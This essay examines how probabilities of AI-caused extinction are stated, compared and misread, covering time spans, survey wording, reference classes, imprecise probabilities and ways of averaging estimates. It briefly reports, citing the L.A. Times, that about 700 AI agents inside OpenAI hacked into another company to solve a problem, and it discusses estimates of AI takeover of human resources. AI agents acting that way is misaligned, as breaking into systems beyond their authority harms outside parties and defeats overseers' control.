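The period a probability covers is easy to lose in a summary. Hubinger gave his figure for "the next decade", which runs to 2036. The body of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) repeats this correctly, but the summary at the top has "this decade", which ends in 2030.

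If the risk is the same every year, a 10 per cent risk over ten years is about 1.05 per cent a year, or about 4.4 per cent from September 2026 to the end of 2030. On the same assumption, if the summary were right and the risk reached 10 per cent by the end of 2030, the ten-year risk would be about 22 per cent, so changing one word more than doubles the risk.

The yearly risk from AI is unlikely to be constant, since most of the danger might come in the few years after somebody builds a sufficiently powerful system. This makes it harder to fill in a missing time span, because a listener cannot convert a ten-year figure into a fifty-year one without knowing when the speaker expects the danger to arrive.

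In *Will AI kill us all*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) points out that Geoffrey Irving gave no time span for his estimate of about 50 per cent. Klainerman sets it beside a figure of 70 per cent within three years, which a news site attributed to Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's figure reportedly applies only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so he may not be more pessimistic than Irving overall. For example, if he thought there was an 80 per cent chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that the risk would then be 5 per cent, his overall figure would be 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 5, or 18 per cent.

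### Survey questions and their wording

Survey questions are written down, but small changes in wording can change the answers. In its 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts put three versions of a question about extinction to different groups of researchers. In the basic version, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

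Another version asked about the same outcome from a single cause, people's inability to control advanced AI systems. This event is narrower, so its probability should have been lower, but the median was 10 per cent and the mean 19.4. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The remaining version limited the basic question to the next hundred years. Its median was 5 per cent, the same as with no time limit, and its mean was 14.4.

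*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the basic question had risen to 10 per cent by the round published in September 2026. A researcher who gave that answer may have been thinking almost entirely of extinction or almost entirely of disempowerment.

The same survey had a much larger discrepancy in its dates. Researchers who estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people put the chance at 50 per cent by 2042. The equivalent date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the dates should be close, and the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such wording effects among the known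 weaknesses of expert surveys.

So three figures of about 10 per cent, all in circulation in 2026, describe three different things.

| Figure | Event | Time span | What people do about the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10%, Hubinger (L.A. Times) | Extinction | Ten years | Not stated |
| 10%, median of AI researchers (Portfolio) | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | Not stated |
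| More than 10% for each of 18 risks (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) | For example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | Carry on as usual |

### The chance that anyone builds it

A speaker can name the event and the date and still leave out information a listener needs. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody builds very powerful AI by 2040. If somebody does, she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it kills everyone by then, and if nobody does, she thinks AI poses no danger. She multiplies 0.5 by 0.2 and announces a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2040.

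Her arithmetic is right, but a listener deciding whether anyone should build the technology needs the 20 per cent figure, because the 10 per cent figure already includes an even chance that nobody builds it. If the highest risk he would accept is 15 per cent, he will accept the risk when he hears 10 per cent but would have refused it if he had heard 20.

Surgeons quote the risk of death for people who have the operation. If that risk is 3 per cent and half the patients who consult a surgeon decide against the operation, he could truthfully tell each new patient that 1.5 per cent of the people who consult him die from it. No patient could use that figure to decide whether to have the operation, because it includes people who declined.

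If a catastrophe requires that someone build the technology, any error from reading the headline number as the risk of building it can only understate that risk. The headline number equals the chance that someone builds the technology multiplied by the risk if they do, and the chance of building cannot exceed 100 per cent. A headline number of 10 per cent therefore implies a risk of at least 10 per cent if the technology is built. The risk is exactly 10 per cent if building is certain, and 80 per cent if the chance of building is one in eight. People who accept at 10 per cent might refuse if they knew the larger figure, while those who already refuse would still do so.

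Headline numbers can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If a shortage of computer chips halved the chance of building the technology by 2040, the forecaster would lower her figure from 10 to 5 per cent, though the technology would be as dangerous as before. Survey wording could also change her figure. If she took the chance of building the technology from a survey that asked researchers about occupations rather than tasks, and they put it at 15 per cent, her figure would be 3 per cent.

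### Numbers that already assume a response

The forecaster's 20 per cent may be an average. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that governments impose strict controls, which would cut the risk to 5 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance that they don't, which would leave it at 55 per cent. The average is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 55, or 20 per cent.

The public can refuse to let anyone build the technology, accept it under strict controls, or accept it without them. On her assumptions, the risk is zero if the public refuses, 5 per cent with strict controls and 55 per cent without them, so the 10 per cent she announced is not the risk of any of the three choices.

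By announcing her estimate, she could make it wrong. If the public found 10 per cent reassuring and put less pressure on governments, the chance of controls might fall from 70 to 40 per cent. The risk from building the technology would then be 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 55, or 35 per cent, and the headline number would have to rise from 10 to 17.5 per cent. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, accept that assessments of existential risk can change the risk itself, so they generally assume "business as usual", meaning that people keep reducing risk about as much as they did when the estimate was made. They suspect that this usually overstates the danger, since it leaves out new technology and better government.

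The experts in the Delphi study answered under two assumptions. When they assumed that people took practical steps to reduce the risks, the number of risks they gave a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. The two sets of answers are much more useful to someone making a choice than one average would be, because the difference between them shows what the experts thought the precautions would achieve.

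Most headline numbers come without any such assumption stated, so listeners have to guess what it is. Richard Hanania asked what a non-expert should do with such varied estimates. In a comment on Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader observed that some of the low estimates must already take into account a ban or strict regulation. It would be a mistake to cite those estimates as a reason not to regulate.

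The effect of an explicit assumption on people's answers is hard to measure. At a public event at Harvard, organisers adapted the AI Impacts question and added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. The median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent range, compared with 5 per cent among researchers in 2023. But *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) also attributes the difference to a self-selected audience, a different answer format and two years of progress in AI, so the added word may have had very little effect.

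### The reference class problem

A speaker who gives the event, the date and the conditions has said what the probability refers to, but not where it comes from. The obvious source is the record of similar cases, though deciding which cases are similar is difficult.

If 15 per cent of 60-year-old smokers die within ten years, and 4 per cent of marathon runners that age do, it is unclear what risk a doctor should quote to a 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons. Nobody has kept records of people who do both, and the doctor cannot use probability theory alone to choose between 15 per cent, 4 per cent and something in between. Any single case belongs to many classes, the outcome is more frequent in some than in others, and the case itself does not determine which class to use. John Venn described this problem in the nineteenth century. Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest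 class with reliable statistics, but that does not help here because neither class contains the other.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, as Ramsey and de Finetti did, as well as those who treat them as frequencies. If a theory requires only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent, it needs no reference class, but it also cannot explain why anyone should let those beliefs guide them. If the beliefs must also fit the known frequencies, the person again has to choose which frequencies. Hájek finds the same difficulty in the other main accounts of probability. On the classical account, for example, probability is the share of equally possible cases that are favourable, and the answer depends on how one divides up the cases.

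Hájek concludes that probabilities are always relative to some class or condition, so there is no need to look for the one true probability of the marathon runner's death. But the doctor still has to choose which relative probability to act on, and he concedes that he has not solved that problem. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that a doctor who calls a patient's probability a degree of belief still has to decide which facts should constrain it.

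Amodei's 25 per cent is consistent with the 75 per cent he gave for a good outcome, but on Hájek's argument, that consistency gives nobody else a reason to adopt his figure.

### An attempt to find comparable cases

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff considered several reference classes that might fit superhuman AI, including species displaced by a more intelligent one, known threats of human extinction, earlier inventions, companies and governments, and defective products. His estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined these classes.

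The estimate depends mostly on which class of cases is chosen for comparison. Comparison with known threats such as asteroids and supernovas gave an average of about 0.005 per cent. Comparison with species that died out when a more capable one arrived gave 6.7 per cent, over a thousand times as much.

Even within one class of cases, the estimate can depend on how one counts them. No invention has yet wiped out humanity, but a frequency of zero would understate the risk, so Freitas-Groff used a standard correction that adds half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival to the record. With *n* dangerous inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1). Counting seven broad categories of dangerous invention gives about 6 per cent, while counting 81 separate inventions gives about 0.6 per cent. His own estimates for this class ranged from 0.61 to 6.33 per cent.

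Freitas-Groff also got a range of 5 to 60 per cent for AI control over the resources people now have, which is a different event from extinction. For most of his classes, the figure is the share of resources that AI should be expected to end up with, rather than the probability of an event. An expected share of 30 per cent could mean that AI is certain to control 30 per cent of resources, or that it has a 30 per cent chance of controlling all of them. The figure also doesn't necessarily measure harm, since he allows that such a takeover could leave people better off.

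Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can always return a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least reveals which class a person has to rely on to reach a high or low figure. The closer someone thinks AI's effect on people will be to people's effect on other animals, the more worried they should be. I find that reply persuasive as far as it goes

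A listener who knows that a figure is based on the extinction of mammoths can judge the comparison for herself. Freitas-Groff calls his exercise rough and does not present his ranges as final.

### Whether any specific number can be justified

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think no specific probability of extinction by AI is reliable enough to guide policy. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, makes this case and goes through the ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend policies that make society more resilient whatever the size of the risk.

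Someone who gives a probability might base it on past cases, as car insurers do. Insurers' estimates might vary by 20 per cent depending on which data they use, which is good enough for their purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a perfect reference class, but they think extinction by AI is too unlike anything on record. They think we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

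A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. The future of AI depends on inventions and political decisions, for which no comparable theory exists.

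A reader of the essay replied that even the asteroid figure leaves out what people would do to prevent an impact. If astronomers were sure that we would deflect any asteroid, the probability of extinction would be almost zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needs to deflect them. Forecasters can describe an asteroid that nobody deflects, but it is much less clear what AI without precautions would be, since companies have to make their systems controllable to sell them.

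Without comparable cases or a theory, a forecaster has only judgement to rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They note that the estimates differ by orders of magnitude and that a good record of forecasting elections does not show skill at forecasting extinction.

The usual reply is that every event is unique in some way, and people regularly forecast unique events successfully. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, pointed out that forecasters could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that unique events can have probabilities, but they argue that the available evidence about AI is too limited to support one. They allow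 that this could change.

The reply therefore shows that Hubinger's probability is meaningful, but not that it is a good one. A forecaster can improve an estimate by breaking the path to extinction into steps, some of which may have precedents, but the result can still be very uncertain. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which a laboratory infection must be followed by a containment failure, yet they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

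Some steps towards an AI catastrophe have more precedents now than in 2024. The L.A. Times reports that in the summer of 2026 about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. This is evidence about whether AI systems will do harmful things in pursuit of a goal, but much weaker evidence about whether they could kill everyone. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that building a pathogen is like assembling Lego without the instructions, and that an attempt would be more likely to fail than work. Xing can dispute that step because people who fear extinction have described it. In the same report, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that scientific claims must be open to disproof. A bare "10 per cent" is much harder to disprove than an argument with separate steps.

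Narayanan and Kapoor demand justification from people who want to restrict AI, because they think a state should not limit anyone's freedom based on a number it cannot explain. Several readers noticed that their essay nevertheless calls such restrictions unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, which is a confident claim about a risk that nobody can estimate. Consent also shifts the burden of proof to anyone who wants to expose others to a danger, because that person has to justify it to them.

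## How uncertain a probability is, and how that can be stated

Someone who has to justify a risk to the people exposed to it can at least tell them how firm the estimate is. Surgeons can routinely do this for a measured death rate, because they can calculate the margin of error from the same records as the rate. Amodei could also have said "25 per cent, give or take 15", but it is less clear what the margin would have meant, because his figure expressed his own degree of belief, and he presumably knows what he believes.

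### What error bars could mean

He might have meant that most other experts give figures between 10 and 40 per cent, or that the evidence rules out figures outside that range without favouring any figure inside it. Or he might have been predicting that nothing he learned in the next few years would move his own estimate outside that range.

Each of these can be true without the others. A hundred experts may agree on 10 per cent because they all relied on the same weak paper, and one good experiment might move them all to 1 per cent or to 60. Two people who have studied a question for years may hold estimates of 0.1 per cent and 25 per cent that almost nothing would change. A listener who hears a range needs to know which of these it describes.

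### The spread between forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI and other dangers, as well as superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting political and economic events. They made forecasts alone and in teams, and explained their reasoning in writing. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the winner, so for distant dates the organisers rewarded people who correctly predicted the other participants' forecasts.

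One question asked for the probability that AI would wipe out humanity, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. The median estimate was 3 per cent among the 29 AI experts who answered and 0.38 per cent among the 88 superforecasters, according to an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. For an AI disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 12 per cent among the experts and 2.13 per cent among the superforecasters.

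Some of this disagreement is about whether anyone will build the technology. In a follow-up survey, participants assumed that AI able to replace human labour had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent, so the experts' median went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. The comparison is rough because the follow-up question did not specify a cause of extinction.

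Individual estimates differ much more than the medians do. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes survey answers in which AI experts put the chance of extinction over the next five years at between 1 in 100 billion and 1 in 10.

A listener might try to decide whose probability to trust by checking who has forecast well in the past. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numerical forecasts partly because they let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* now provides such a record for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. On four tests of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability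 of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3 per cent likely and the experts 8.6 per cent.

The people who gave lower estimates of extinction risk were also more wrong about how fast AI would improve, which is a reason to discount their estimates somewhat. But across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields, and the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

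Skill at predicting other people's answers does not settle the question either. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure had a median of 0.24 per cent for extinction by 2100, compared with 3 per cent for all the experts, but that group contained only five people. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another's answers, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts together.

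The way a survey asks for a probability can affect the answer more than the choice of respondents. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2 per cent for extinction by AI. In a follow-up, it gave participants from the same sample the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI, the latter 600,000 times smaller than the original 2 per cent.

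titotal attributes the fall to anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain guess to drift towards whatever number a person has just encountered. Percentages may do this too, since people rarely use them for anything below 1 per cent. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed, and specialists may be steadier than the public. Still, few of these respondents can have held a firm opinion that the question merely brought out.

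### Weight and resilience

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished how probable a conclusion is from how much evidence bears on it, which he called the weight of the argument. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes admitted that he was unsure how important the idea was.

Suppose one coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and a second coin is visibly bent but has never been tossed. A person who can't tell which side the bend favours will give heads a probability of one half for both coins. Then each coin lands heads ten times in a row. If she began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, her probability of heads on the next toss is now about 50.5 per cent for the first coin and 92 per cent for the bent one.

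In the 1970s, the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a measure of this kind of stability, which he called resilience. A probability's resilience is relative to a list of things a person might learn. It equals one minus the largest change in the probability that learning anything on the list would cause.

Two engineers might both put the risk from a new AI system at 10 per cent before a laboratory runs a safety test, and both give the test a one-in-six chance of a bad result. The first would raise her estimate to 50 per cent after a bad result and lower it to 2 per cent after a good one. The second would move to 15 or 9 per cent. Weighted by the chance of each result, both pairs of estimates average 10 per cent, as consistency requires. But relative to this test, the first engineer's number has a resilience of 0.60 and the second's has 0.95. It would be rash to accept or refuse the risk on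 the first engineer's number before the test, but there is less reason to wait if relying on the second's.

Opinions about extinction by AI seem to be closer to the second engineer's. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, spend eight weeks trying to understand each other. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not the reason they changed their estimates.

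The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. For a typical pair of one worried person and one sceptic, 22.7 percentage points apart, the answer to one of the best questions should narrow the gap by about 1.2 points on average. This figure does not directly measure either person's resilience, because both could move in the same direction and leave the gap unchanged. It suggests, though, that agreement by 2030 is unlikely.

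A resilient probability isn't always based on good evidence. The sceptics in the study tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. People can hold such starting points very firmly on little evidence. In the extreme case, someone who gives an event a probability of exactly zero can never revise it in the normal way, because evidence multiplies the odds and zero times anything is zero. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, some participants in the 2022 tournament answered zero, and most of those who did were superforecasters.

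### Imprecise probabilities

A person with too little evidence to single out one probability could also give a range or set of probabilities, called an imprecise probability. The statistician Peter Walley developed the theory in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), beginning with bets. De Finetti's bettor has a single fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if an event happens, but Walley allowed separate buying and selling prices. Someone might buy the ticket for up to 1p, sell it only for 40p or more, and do neither at prices in between. Her probability for the event is then 1 to 40 per cent.

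The philosopher James Joyce defended such ranges in papers published in 2005 and 2010. He argued that a precise number can express information that the person doesn't have. With the bent coin, someone might arrive at exactly one half by spreading her belief evenly over every possible bias. That commits her to a probability of exactly one in ten that the coin lands heads less than 10 per cent of the time, and nothing she knows about the coin supports that figure. Joyce would let her keep every probability that fits her evidence. Her state of mind then resembles a committee whose members each have a precise opinion, and she believes only what all of them accept.

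A range of 1 to 40 per cent still guides some decisions. A person whose acceptance threshold is 0.1 per cent can refuse, since every number in the range is too high for her. Someone with a threshold of 5 per cent cannot decide from the range alone, because only some of its numbers are acceptable to him. A forecaster can also give a range too wide to be useful, such as "between 0 and 100 per cent", which is always correct.

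Adam Elga objected in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that imprecise probabilities permit foolish series of bets. Suppose a woman's probability that governments will agree a treaty on AI by 2030 is 10 to 80 per cent. Somebody offers her a bet that loses $10 if they agree one and wins $15 if they don't. Immediately afterwards, whether or not she took the first bet, she can take a second that wins $15 if they do and loses $10 if they don't.

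If she takes both, she gains $5 whatever happens. But at 80 per cent the first bet has an expected loss of $5, and at 10 per cent the second has an expected loss of $7.50. Most rules for imprecise probabilities therefore allow her to turn down each bet and end up with nothing, when she could have had $5 for certain. A person who has a single probability and cares only about the money will always take at least one of the bets, because he will accept the first if his probability is below 60 per cent and the second if it is above 40 per cent.

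One reply is that she should judge the two bets as a plan. She knows both are coming, and taking both beats refusing both at every probability in her range, so she can rule out in advance refusing both. Elga answered that once she has refused the first bet, it is in the past. She then faces the same choice as a woman who was offered only the second bet, and that woman may refuse it. Defenders of planning think a sensible person sticks to a plan she had good reason to make, much as someone who has paid for half a course of treatment may have a reason to finish it. The dispute is still open, but Elga has probably shown that people with imprecise probabilities need some rule about sequences of choices that people with precise ones do not.

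The objection has less force against using a range to disclose a risk. Elga asks how a person should decide, given what she believes. A developer who says "1 to 40 per cent" to the people exposed to a risk is giving them evidence, and if they agree with Elga, they can settle on a single number before they decide. If he gives them only "15 per cent", they cannot recover the range.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

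In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests another way to report thin evidence. He draws on a theory of evidence that the mathematician Glenn Shafer published in 1976, building on work by the statistician Arthur Dempster.

Lohn uses the example of a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star is one side in six, or 17 per cent, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of rolling one is 67 per cent. The gap between the two numbers is ignorance. For a catastrophe, Lohn proposes that experts give a triplet [C, N, I], where C is how certain they are that it will happen, N is how certain they are that it won't, and I is how much they don't know. The three add up to one. Belief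 is C, and Plausibility is C + I. For a star on the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

An expert who says "25 per cent" might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0]. She then has substantial evidence that there will be no catastrophe, and Plausibility is only 25 per cent. Or she might mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], in which case she has almost no evidence either way and Plausibility is 99.7 per cent. Lohn shows that it is arithmetically possible for the worried group and the sceptics to agree about the evidence for catastrophe. The sceptics' 0.1 per cent fits [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], and the worried group's 25 per cent fits [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. If those were their real opinions, they would disagree only about how good the evidence for safety is. But Lohn thinks the two groups' stated reasons point to different levels of Belief. He also sometimes calls the event in that study extinction, though the institute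 asked about existential catastrophe, which is broader.

Lohn converts a triplet to a probability by dividing C by C + N, which ignores the unknown part, I. He says in a footnote that this in effect treats ignorance as even odds, but even odds would count half of I towards catastrophe, giving a probability of C + I/2.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | C ÷ (C + N) | C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
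| [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], the die | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

For the die, the answer depends on what one assumes about the hidden sides, and the evidence doesn't show which assumption is right. Lohn's formula gives 1/3, which is correct if the hidden sides have stars as often as the visible ones. Giving each hidden side even odds of having a star leads to 5/12. Someone who started out thinking every number of stars from zero to six was equally likely would get 11/30, or about 37 per cent.

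The formula works less well for the bottom row of the table, where an expert has some evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance, yet the resulting probability of catastrophe is 1. Lohn does not convert this triplet himself, because he presents it as a case where an expert says "probability" but means Belief. But the formula also gives certainty for [0.001, 0, 0.999], which describes someone who knows almost nothing. The formula works best when there is a fair amount of evidence on both sides, which experts on AI catastrophe often lack. A listener would do better to keep the triplet than to convert it.

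The triplets are more useful for showing how much a bare percentage leaves out. Suppose two experts with independent evidence put the probability of catastrophe at 15 and 20 per cent. If the remainder in each case is ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32 per cent. If the remainder is confidence in safety, their agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, their agreement on safety is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and the other 0.29 is conflict between them. One rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a combined Belief in catastrophe of 3 per cent. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 4.2 per cent.

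Experts who have read the same papers are not independent, so Lohn recommends combining their estimates with a kind of average, which keeps the combined figure between the two originals. He accepts that the choice of rule can produce strange results and that experts have had less practice with triplets than with probabilities. Belief and ignorance are also still opinions, and nobody can measure whether an expert knows 0.4 per cent of what matters. But Lohn's practical advice does not depend on the arithmetic. He wants officials to keep asking for the probability, and then to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

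### The chance that the argument is wrong

Sometimes an expert does have an argument that leads to a definite number. A listener then needs to allow for the chance that the argument is mistaken, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The expert's calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability the listener wants is

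P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks very solid, and a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, she thinks the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The case where the report is sound adds about one in a billion to her estimate of the risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Her total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

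One chance in a thousand is a low estimate of how likely an argument is to be flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of medical research which suggests that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can also fail in several places. The general theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. If the theory and the calculation each have a 99 per cent chance of being good enough, and the model has the same chance when the theory holds, the chance that all three are good enough is about 97 per cent.

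The smaller the stated risk, the more it matters to allow for errors in the reasoning behind it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which a physicist put the chance of a disaster at a particle collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. When the stated risk is that small, the chance of an error in the reasoning is practically all that counts. Ord and colleagues think that allowing for errors would change a risk of 10 per cent very little, perhaps to 10.001 per cent.

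That holds if the argument is almost certainly sound, but arguments about AI catastrophe are much less secure. Suppose a listener thinks an argument for a 10 per cent risk has an even chance of being sound. If she thinks the risk would be 1 per cent if the argument were unsound, her own probability is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or 5.5 per cent. If she thinks the risk would then be 20 per cent, perhaps because the flaw might be an overlooked danger, her probability is 15 per cent. Doubt about the argument for a moderate probability can therefore raise or lower it. A sceptic who rejects an argument for 10 per cent still needs a reason to think the risk is low.

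A listener who is given only a number can't begin this calculation. Amodei gave no argument for his 25 per cent on stage, so his listener has no A to assess.

### Distributions and how to average them

Some forecasters would replace the single number with a full distribution, which gives the probability of each level of risk. Bates did this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, written for an essay contest on AI run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation. His model divides the path to a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI into steps. He collected people's estimates of each step's probability, given that the earlier steps had happened, and combined many possible sets of answers into a distribution of total risk.

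Multiplying uncertain probabilities tends to produce a lopsided distribution. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and each one's probability is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent, independently of the rest. The average for each step is 50 per cent, so the average total risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. But the total risk is below 1 per cent in 11 of the 16 possible combinations. The average is much higher than that mainly because of the one combination in which every step has a probability of 90 per cent, which gives a total risk of about 66 per cent.

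Bates concluded that "means are misleading" and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent. He got his headline figure of 1.6 per cent by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying *n* sets of odds together and taking the *n*th root. The arithmetic mean of the same distribution was 9.65 per cent, six times as high, and much of the discussion of his essay was about which mean to use.

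If a fair coin decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent or 49 per cent, the arithmetic average of the two risks is 25 per cent. The geometric mean of their odds, 1 to 99 and 49 to 51, corresponds to a probability of about 9 per cent. If a separate coin toss set the risk for each of a thousand planets, about 250 of them would suffer the catastrophe. Someone deciding whether to accept the risk should therefore use 25 per cent.

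Bates could defend his choice on the grounds that his distribution comes from people's forecasts. The geometric mean of the odds is a reasonable way to combine several experts' estimates, because it keeps one high estimate from outweighing several very low ones. But when Bates says we probably live in one of the safer worlds, he is treating the combined distribution as a description of the worlds we might be in, and the probability of catastrophe is then the arithmetic mean. On that reading, his model supports a figure near 10 per cent. He preferred not to rest his case on either average, and a reader who sees the whole distribution can calculate both.

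### Whether only the average matters

Someone may object that if the arithmetic average is the right number for a decision, the rest of the distribution is irrelevant. A person with an even chance of facing a 0 per cent or a 50 per cent risk of death is as likely to die as someone who faces a known risk of 25 per cent. On this view, it should not matter to her how the 25 per cent is made up, because she will make the choice only once and cannot learn from earlier rounds.

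The objection is correct about the chance of dying, and it explains why decision-makers cannot refuse to use rough numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that cost-benefit analysis often relies on imprecise and contested probabilities that experts have to derive from qualitative judgements, and argues that there is no alternative when doing nothing is itself an option.

But people can usually wait before deciding whether to build a technology. Suppose a year of research would reveal whether the risk is 0 or 50 per cent. The woman can then wait and accept only if it turns out to be 0, which keeps an even chance of getting the benefits and exposes her to no risk of catastrophe. If the 25 per cent came from a lottery whose odds everyone already knew, she would learn nothing from the same year of research. She would therefore have good reason to wait in the first case and refuse in the second,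 even if two developers had truthfully quoted her the same 25 per cent. Waiting delays the benefits, and she can judge whether the delay is worthwhile only if she knows that the risk might turn out to be zero.

The woman bases her decision on her own average probability, and the developer's number is only one piece of evidence for it. If she starts at 1 per cent and he tells her 25 per cent, how far she should move depends on what he knows that she doesn't. Ten years of test results might move her most of the way to 25 per cent, while a hunch might hardly move her. Her average therefore depends on how much evidence supports his number, even for a choice she will make only once.

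Some people would treat the unknown 25 per cent as worse than the known one even if no research were possible and they trusted the average completely. Economists call this ambiguity aversion and disagree about whether it is a mistake.

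## Ambiguity aversion and the choices of the people exposed

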